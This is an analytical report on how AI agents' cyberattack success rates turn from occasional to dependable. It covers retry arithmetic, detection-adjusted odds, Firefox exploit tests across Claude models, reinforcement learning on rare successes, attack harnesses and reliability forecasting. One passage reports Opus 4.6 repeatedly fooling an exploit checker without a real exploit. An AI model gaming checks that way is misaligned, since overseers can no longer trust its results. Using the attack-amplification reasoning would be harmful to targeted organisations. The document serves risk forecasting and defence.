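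The table compares three sets of targets on which a tool succeeds 30 percent of the time on average. It shows the share of targets in each set that an attacker would get into after repeated attempts on every target.

| Chance of success on each target | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every target | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 60% on half of the targets, zero on the other half | 30% | 47% | 50% |
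| 100% on three targets in ten, zero on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Real results tend to fall between the first row and the last. Brown and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fix faults in real software. It solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. If the model had had a 15.9 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 27 attempts would have been enough to solve 99 percent of them. Repetition did not help models in the Pythia family, which solved no programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

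*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains the pattern. On any one problem, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, every two further attempts roughly halve the chance of having none. Across a mixed set, the easy problems are solved early and the nearly impossible ones remain, so the average failure rate often follows a power law, in which halving the unsolved share means multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.3, that factor is about ten, so an attacker who has broken into the easy half of a set of targets would need about ten times as many attempts to get into half of the rest.

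This also affects how testers should spend their money. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a small number of attempts to estimate how success rates vary across problems, and from that predict the results of a much larger number. Their method concentrates the attempts on the hardest problems, where it matters whether the success rate is one in a thousand or zero. Easy problems need less testing because a model that solves one 25 percent of the time is nearly certain to solve it within a few dozen tries, as is a model that solves it 75 percent of the time.

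When cyberattacks fail repeatedly, the shared cause can be the network itself. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 simulated attacks in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five state-linked hacking groups. AI agents also defended the two target networks. All 10 attacks on a company network succeeded, and all 10 on a military network failed or ended in stalemate, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which of two models defended. The overall success rate of 50 percent would imply an 88 percent chance of at least one success in three attempts if attempts were independent, but that figure fits neither network. On the military network, the attackers ran out of promising routes and kept scanning in loops, so another attempt of the same kind would probably have ended the same way.

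Shared failures can come from the agent too. Wiz Research and Irregular's agents failed one challenge in every run because they never searched public code archives for leaked passwords. In an investigation of a real incident, an agent worked for an hour within the search area it had been given and found nothing. A human investigator who searched more widely found the cause in about five minutes. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than pass@k predicts, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude such learning from their model.

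### When the defender notices

So far, a failed attempt has cost only money. Suppose instead that the defender catches each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that being caught ends the campaign. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. The attacker succeeds with probability *p*, loses the campaign with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or fails unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) and tries again. If *S* is the chance of eventual success, then *S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, and solving for *S* gives:

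*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, the attacker eventually succeeds 46 percent of the time. Without detection, unlimited retries would make success certain. With *p* = 0.01, the attacker will probably fail even against an inattentive defender. If *d* is only 0.05, the chance of eventual success is 17 percent, because the campaign lasts about 17 attempts on average and a success would take about 100.

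At these low rates, a tenfold improvement in stealth helps an attacker about as much as a tenfold improvement in skill. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.1 would lift the 17 percent to 69 percent, and cutting *d* from 0.05 to 0.005 would lift it to 67 percent. A test that records only successes would miss the improvement in stealth.

The value of *d* varies greatly between defenders. During AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The repetition itself made the activity easier to detect, so *d* may rise with each retry. If it does, the formula overstates how well a persistent attacker would do.

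In the formula, *d* must stand for the chance that the defender both notices the attack and stops it, because a defender can detect an intruder and still fail to remove it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On a military intelligence network, the attacking agent took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when Opus 4.6 was defending. On a company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

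An attacker with many possible victims can accept being caught by most of them. If a campaign has a 17 percent chance against each of ten similar organisations, and discovery by one does not alert the others, it has an 84 percent chance of getting into at least one. Organisations that share warnings quickly can remove much of this advantage.

### Which tasks reward retrying

Heelan distinguishes work that an attacker can finish offline from work inside the victim's network. An agent can write and test an exploit on the attacker's own computer, where the victim can't see failed attempts. Moving between the victim's machines, keeping access and copying data out all require some trial and error on the real system, where one wrong action can end the operation. Heelan's results are weak evidence about these tasks, because using more computing power doesn't give the attacker more chances to get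 them right.

| Task | Consequence of a failed attempt | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit offline | Lost time and computing; the defender sees nothing | Cost per success, *c*/*p* |
| Trying many unrelated targets | Perhaps one lost target | Cost per success, *c*/*p* |
| Moving through one defended network | Possible discovery and loss of access | Eventual success, *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) |
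| Striking several targets at once | Possible failure of the whole operation | Chance that all succeed, *p*<sup>*k*</sup> |

Failures can also be private but slow, as in laboratory work, where a single retry may take weeks.

For the live tasks, Heelan suggests watching a lawful job with the same structure. Engineers who keep a company's systems running can also do irreversible damage with one wrong command, such as deleting the main database. If companies start selling agents that do this job with general-purpose models, those models can probably also handle much of a live intrusion.

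### Reliability has improved more slowly than average ability

Rabanser and colleagues measured how far agents are from that kind of dependability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one simulating airline customer service and the other requiring web research and work with files. They ran each task five times to measure consistency. Their reliability score also reflects how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether its confidence matches its results. Average accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones in the more open-ended research tasks.

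An attacker may not mind low consistency. The study scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. A business would prefer the first agent because it could learn which jobs to assign. An attacker who can easily try each task three times would prefer the second, because it would solve 88 percent of the tasks instead of 50 percent.

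The study did not test hacking, and its newest models predate the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeds is necessarily consistent, but they considered the models of the time far from always succeeding on realistic tasks. Models have since come close to that on at least one difficult cyber task.

Slow progress in reliability matters little for crime against thousands of targets but a great deal for a single careful intrusion. An intelligence service hidden in one government network could lose years of work through one clumsy command. It might therefore have an expert approve every action before the agent carries it out, as a security researcher did in one part of AISI's cloud exercise. That should prevent some of the worst mistakes, but the operation would move only as fast as the expert could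 approve actions, and the service would need an expert for each operation.

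## How an occasional success becomes a dependable one

AI agents have slowly become more reliable across many everyday tasks, but their reliability on a single dangerous task can rise within weeks, as it did in a test Anthropic built around the Firefox browser.

### From two exploits to 181

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high-severity. Ben Asher and colleagues then tested whether the model could also exploit them. They gave it the vulnerabilities it had reported and told it to read a file on the target computer and write a copy elsewhere, working from inside Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Code in a web page normally can't access such files, so a correct copy proved that the attack had worked.

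Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, describe about 350 runs with varied hints about which code to examine. The runs cost about $4,000 in total. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, or one for every $2,000, and five other Claude models produced none. The researchers did not know why Opus 4.6 could exploit this flaw and not the others, but suspected that it was unusually easy to exploit. They called the result an early warning sign. Opus 4.6 was still much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but the researchers thought this gap was unlikely to last long.

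In this test it lasted a month. On April 7, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic ran 250 trials, according to the model's system card, a document that describes its tests before release, so the success rate was 72.4 percent. It had sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 found into 50 categories and ran five trials from each. Luck cannot explain the change, because two successes in 250 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 3 percent, and 181 with about 66 to 78 percent.

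The warning gave the public even less time than these dates suggest. Carlini and colleagues described work from the month before April 7, so Anthropic was already testing the stronger model at about the time it published the warning.

The new version of the test also gave half marks for partial control, meaning a crash that the model could steer. In *Firefox 147*, hugobowne reads Anthropic's charts as showing that Opus 4.6 reached at least partial control in 15.2 percent of runs. The table compares this with later results from Anthropic's June and September system cards. The last column divides the number of full exploits by the number of runs that reached at least partial control.

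| Model | Reported | At least partial control | Full exploit | Share of those runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |

Opus 4.6 had gained partial control in about one run in seven but almost never finished. Partial control was therefore much easier to notice than the two exploits, but it could not be used to predict when a model would learn to finish. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in June, often gained partial control but completed only 8.8 percent of its runs. By September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was completing 98 percent.

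### Objections to the comparison

All these tests ran the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which stops code that has taken over one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* reports that several security researchers were unimpressed. One of them, Philo Groves, complained that the attack needed common protections switched off and built on flaws Opus had already found. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that Firefox 148 had fixed the flaws before Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal test.

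These objections are good reasons not to treat 72.4 percent as the chance of breaking into an ordinary user's computer. They matter less when comparing the models, which were all tested on the same weakened target and started from the same crashes.

The headline comparison of 2 with 181 has a different fault, because the March and April tests were not the same. In March the hints varied from run to run. In April each run had a fixed starting point, and the model could survey all the crashes and choose the most promising. This matters little, since Opus 4.6 also took the April version and scored 0.8 percent, or two runs in 250. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* still relies on the comparison, though its author withdraws an earlier claim that Mythos could break into almost any computer.

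A more serious limitation is that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4 percent, although the model still gained at least partial control in about 85 percent of runs. It had become fairly dependable at exploiting two easy flaws but still succeeded only occasionally with the rest. This may be enough for an attacker, because an attack needs only one flaw and picking the easiest is part of the skill. But the 181 Firefox exploits relied on very few flaws. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 used one.

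Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws. Anthropic guessed from a few transcripts that the model had recognised these two as the best candidates, failed to exploit them, and neglected others it could have exploited. A low success rate can therefore come from choosing the wrong targets as well as from a lack of skill.

Later work has largely answered the objection about the sandbox, at least on whether models can escape one at all. Carlini and colleagues reported a separate browser exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five complete attacks that an unreleased model had built against widely used software. According to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*,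 one of them worked on a standard installation of Google's Chrome browser. Loading a web page started the computer's Calculator program, a common and harmless way to prove control. However, a list of successes without the number of attempts can't show how dependable the model was.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

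Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above the 2025 average, but Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for vulnerabilities, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The two exploits in March were therefore a good warning about the ability to exploit flaws, which was still rare, but the ability to find them was already common and changed less.

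### Training on the occasional success

A developer can use a model's rare successes to make further successes more common. The method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and it works best when a program can check the result. One widely used version goes as follows:

1. The developer has the model attempt the same task several times, say 16. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
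2. A program checks each attempt and scores it 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The program subtracts the average score of the group from each attempt's score.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the choices made in attempts with a positive result become more likely and those in attempts with a negative result become less likely.
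5. The developer repeats the process over many tasks.

If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average score is 0.0625. The successful attempt gets an adjusted score of 0.9375 and each of the others gets −0.0625, so training strongly reinforces whatever the successful attempt did. If all 16 fail, the average and every adjusted score are zero, and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt came within a single step of success. It also learns nothing if all 16 succeed.

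With success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and so teaches something, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If the model never solves a task, no group of attempts is useful. At 0.8 percent, Opus 4.6's success rate on the Firefox test, about one in eight groups of 16 attempts would be useful. At 30 percent, nearly all of them would be. Progress can therefore speed up once the first successes appear, because each improvement makes the next group more likely to be useful. A model that has succeeded twice in 250 attempts is much better placed to improve than one that has never succeeded, although the two look almost equally harmless on a chart.

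Rewarding partial progress can supply the missing signal. If the checker also rewarded partial control, which Opus 4.6 achieved in about 15 percent of runs, about 93 percent of groups would contain at least one attempt worth reinforcing. Developers can also start with easier tasks, give hints, or first train the model on expert solutions. All of these methods need a checker that the model cannot fool. Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen theirs several times because Opus 4.6 kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit, and training against a weak checker would have rewarded that cheating.

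Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after the training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. But as attempts increased to dozens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, and that it narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

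Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers reached by sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. This reply matters less for hacking, because faulty reasoning is much less likely to produce a working exploit than to produce a correct number.

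Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) challenged the conclusion more directly in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of problems, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest. So Yue and colleagues may have measured only the effect of short training on familiar kinds of problem. None of these studies tested hacking, and all of them used models far smaller than the leading ones.

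Both sides agree that the training makes occasional successes more frequent, which matters most for an early warning. They disagree about what it means when a model fails every time. If Yue and colleagues are right, several thousand failures in a row are fairly good evidence that this kind of training alone will not produce the ability, but if Liu and colleagues are right, long enough training might still produce it.

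The method needs access to the model's parameters, a supply of checkable tasks and enough computing power. Developers have all three, and a well-funded attacker could have them too if the model is open-weight.

### More computing for each attempt

A user who cannot train a model can still let it work for longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models with different token budgets on its early cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the model.

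Unlike repeated short attempts, a longer attempt lets the agent keep what it has learned. It can rule out a dead end once, whereas it might have to rediscover the same one in each of 25 fresh attempts.

Because the gains are logarithmic, there are also limits to what more computing can achieve. On The Last Ones, the tenfold increase in budget took Opus 4.6 from an average of about 10 steps to about 16, out of 32. If the pattern had continued, which nobody has tested, an average run would have needed nearly 500 times the larger budget to finish, or about $40,000. Two months later, Mythos Preview began finishing the range on the budget Opus 4.6 had already used. Someone willing to pay for more computing can get an ability a few months earlier, but a better model often makes the expense unnecessary.

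Some agents also give up too early. An attacker could take a few minutes to add an automatic message that tells them to keep trying. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits against the JavaScript engine in Chrome, the testing software sent such a message whenever a model stopped before using up its budget. According to Anthropic's September system card, this raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the test's 16 stages.

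### Tools and automatic checks

The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. Google's security researchers showed this in 2024 with Project Naptime, which let a model reason at length and gave it a debugger for watching a program run and an automatic check of every result. This software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one common type of flaw from 5 to 100 percent. Its successor, Big Sleep, moved from test problems to real programs. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, before the faulty version was officially released.

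Automatic checks let a user discard failed attempts, and they also let the agent correct itself while it works. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude did best when it had a trusted tool, which they call a task verifier, to check whether it had reached its goal. The agent could keep revising until the tool confirmed success, so an unreliable first draft could still lead to a dependable result.

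Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm with a large US defence business, saw a similar effect when it ranked 18 models by how far each could get through an intrusion into a corporate network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos finished unaided. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that organises a model's work and tools, and that model matched Mythos. Booz Allen concluded that testing models in isolation understates the risk. One model with one harness is weak evidence for a general rule, and the firm has a commercial interest in the threat, but the result agrees with Google's. A harness may take only weeks to write, and anyone who has it can reuse it with the next model.

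People can also make success more likely by dividing the work. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, built a complete attack on Chrome in August. XBOW ran parallel campaigns with narrower goals and joined the results, rather than asking one agent for the whole attack. The work took six days, compared with two months for the company's first attack of this kind and, by its estimate, six to nine months for a team of four before language models. Google paid a reward of $250,000. The six-day figure is the company's own. Its experts chose how to divide the task, so the case shows what unreliable agents can do under skilled direction.

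### A better model

Anthropic attributes the jump in April to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work independently, not directly to any of these routes. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Anthropic gave a similar account of Opus 5, which completed more than half of its runs on the Firefox test.

Outsiders cannot check this, and "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. Training a model to fix bugs also teaches it how programs fail, and developers commonly train programming skills with the checkable rewards described above. But other companies' models have made similar gains. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend in exploit writing. If the general explanation is right, a developer cannot avoid the ability just by leaving hacking out of the training,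 and a model's improvement at ordinary programming is a reason to repeat the tests for dangerous abilities.

Models become dependable at some tasks before others. In another Anthropic test, the model must find an unknown flaw in fully updated open-source software and then take control of the program. Opus 4.6 never did this in about 7,000 runs, while Mythos Preview did it on ten targets. On a later version of the test with about 830 starting points, Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 12, Mythos 5 on 13 and Mythos 5.1 on 17, or about 2 percent. But Mythos 5.1 scored 98 percent on the Firefox test, where it could choose from a supply of known flaws.

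ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real vulnerabilities, falls between these extremes because the model must exploit the particular flaw it is given. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, succeeded on 341 of them, or 39 percent. Some of the flaws cannot lead to a full exploit. Epoch AI used an estimate that about 65 percent can, at least with standard protections off, which would mean the model succeeded on about 60 percent of the exploitable flaws. The model is already a dependable tool for an attacker who can use any exploitable flaw, but not for one who needs to exploit a specific flaw.

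### What slows the change

Small errors multiply over a long attack, as in the earlier example with 20 steps. With 32 steps and a 95 percent chance of success on each, an agent that cannot recover from mistakes finishes with probability 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19 percent. The same arithmetic can produce sudden jumps:

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0.8% |
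| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.97% | 99% |

The first and third rows happen to match the Firefox scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Those exploits did not consist of 32 equal steps, but the table shows how a moderate improvement in each part of a task can take an agent from almost always failing to usually succeeding. This is one way to reconcile Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead with a ninetyfold rise on a single test. Going from 72 to 99 percent overall is harder, because the agent must cut its error rate per step by a factor of about 32.

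If the agent notices every error and can retry each failed step once, with the same 95 percent chance of success, its chance of completing a step rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 19 to 92 percent. A model can therefore become much more dependable by learning to notice its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. The benefit disappears when a mistake cannot be undone, for example because it has alerted a defender.

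Agents can only correct errors they can detect, and some tasks have no easy way to check for them. A program that corrupts its own memory usually crashes, so a testing tool can recognise the flaw automatically. But a program with a logic flaw breaks one of its own rules while appearing to run normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had three runs at each of 21 known logic flaws. It found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow, so most of the difficulty lay in knowing what would count as an error.

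Models are improving at this too, but more gradually than on the Firefox test. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may account for part of the gain, since the newest models recalled most of the flaws disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code. Of the nine flaws that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

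Rare conditions cause a different kind of delay, because a system meets them too seldom to learn from them. Self-driving cars are an example. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A year earlier, no entrant had covered eight miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the general public 15 years after the 2005 race, in one part of Phoenix, Arizona. Most driving is routine, but a car that carries passengers must also handle rare situations, such as unusual roadworks or a child behind a parked van, and engineers cannot let it learn to do so by crashing repeatedly.

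On a network the attacker did not choose, a model that succeeds 98 percent of the time on familiar software may fail because of a single old machine of a kind that was not in its training data. Attackers with many possible victims can avoid much of this problem by choosing networks that resemble the ones their tools already handle.

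## Forecasting when a capability will become reliable

Models went from rarely to routinely succeeding on the Firefox test within about two months, while driverless cars took 15 years to get from a desert race to public streets. To judge where another ability will fall between these extremes, forecasters need a measure of progress that stays comparable as models improve and old tests become too easy. Many use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

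### Estimating a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score. In early 2026 it had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they took a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours.
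2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no such times for a task, a researcher estimates one.
3. The model attempts each task about six to eight times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80 percent is its 80 percent time horizon.

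The curve has the form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*β*</sup>. In March, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

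A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies between 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

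AISI uses the same approach for cyber tasks but focuses on the 80 percent horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running on AISI's small standard computing budget, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

### How fast horizons are growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours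 on a new, harder collection of tasks.

The answer depends heavily on the period. In January, METR (2026) fitted trends to its own data from three different starting points:

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
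| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Data up to then | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Largely software | Data up to then | 3.6 months |

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, the estimated horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

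Small differences in the doubling time change the forecast date a lot. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or 4.9 doublings, which would take more than three years at 8 months per doubling and nearly two at 4.7. But about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt and with the same computing cap. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but no plausible correction would make the 8-month trend look right. AISI had said that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

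### The wait between 50 and 99 percent

An attacker who can retry may be satisfied with a 50 percent success rate, but one who has a single chance needs a rate closer to 99 percent. Forecasters need to estimate how long a capability will take to improve from 50 percent to around 99 percent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Survival statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the agent completes tasks of length *T*<sub>50</sub> half the time, a task twice as long amounts to two such stretches in a row, so it succeeds a quarter of the time, and a task three times as long succeeds an eighth of the time. In general:

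success rate = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>

*T*<sub>50</sub> therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Solving for *t* gives the task length at which the agent's success rate is *p*, which is *T*<sub>50</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*). This length is 0.32 *T*<sub>50</sub> for an 80 percent success rate and about 0.014 *T*<sub>50</sub> for 99 percent.

To raise the success rate on a given task from 50 to 80 percent, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 3.1 (1/0.32), or 1.6 doublings. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes a 69-fold increase.

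| Success rate | Doublings needed after 50% | Wait if horizons double every 4.7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 29 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 44 months | 34 months |

When Ord wrote, METR's doubling time was about 7 months, and he put the wait for 99 percent at about four years.

The same calculation can start from any success rate. In May, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If its true rate was 60 percent, a successor would reach 80 percent in four to six months and 99 percent in 20 to 27 months. The wait for 99 percent protects only targets where a failed attempt ends the campaign, because elsewhere an attacker can try again.

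#### Comparison with measured horizons

The constant-hazard model fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading AI model of early 2025, well. Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. The fit was worse for later models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent and 27 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of 0.09. Opus 4.6's ratio was about 0.10. At these ratios, the wait from 50 to 80 percent reliability would be 12 to 16 months, about twice as long as the constant-hazard model predicts.

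Some of this gap probably comes from the shape of the curve METR fits, on which a capable model almost never fails a very easy task. A few careless failures on short tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. METR checked this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours, so the ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon rose to more than 0.2.

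By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which every model's hazard appeared to fall during a task, so an agent that got through the early part was less likely to fail later. The new model replaces *t*/*T*<sub>50</sub> in the formula with (*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is 1 for a constant hazard and was about 0.6 for most AI models. Using 0.6 means dividing all the waits in the table by 0.6, so going from 50 to 99 percent would take 37 to 48 months.

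OpenAI's figures for its own research work, in *Research acceleration* (2026), also suggest that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. In October, agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the second figure should have been about 21 percent.

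Ord also warned that METR's curve fits the data about as well as his new one but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer. At current rates of progress, the horizon takes 16 to 20 months to grow by a factor of 20. He concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99 percent reliability.

#### Does the hazard really fall?

A hazard that appears to fall may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45 percent on four-hour tasks and 25 percent on 16-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45 percent at four hours would give only 4 percent at 16. The averages make the agent seem less likely to fail the longer it works, but its hazard is constant on each task, and its successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

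Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a standard horizon curve can never rule out a hazard that rises during each task, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because if an agent tends to pass every time or fail every time, differences between tasks explain much of the curve's shape. One analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that 83 percent of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. On METR's older collection of tasks, Zhao's test gave evidence against a falling hazard for all five leading models. On the newer collection, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also relies on assumptions that researchers cannot check with these data, such as that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one.

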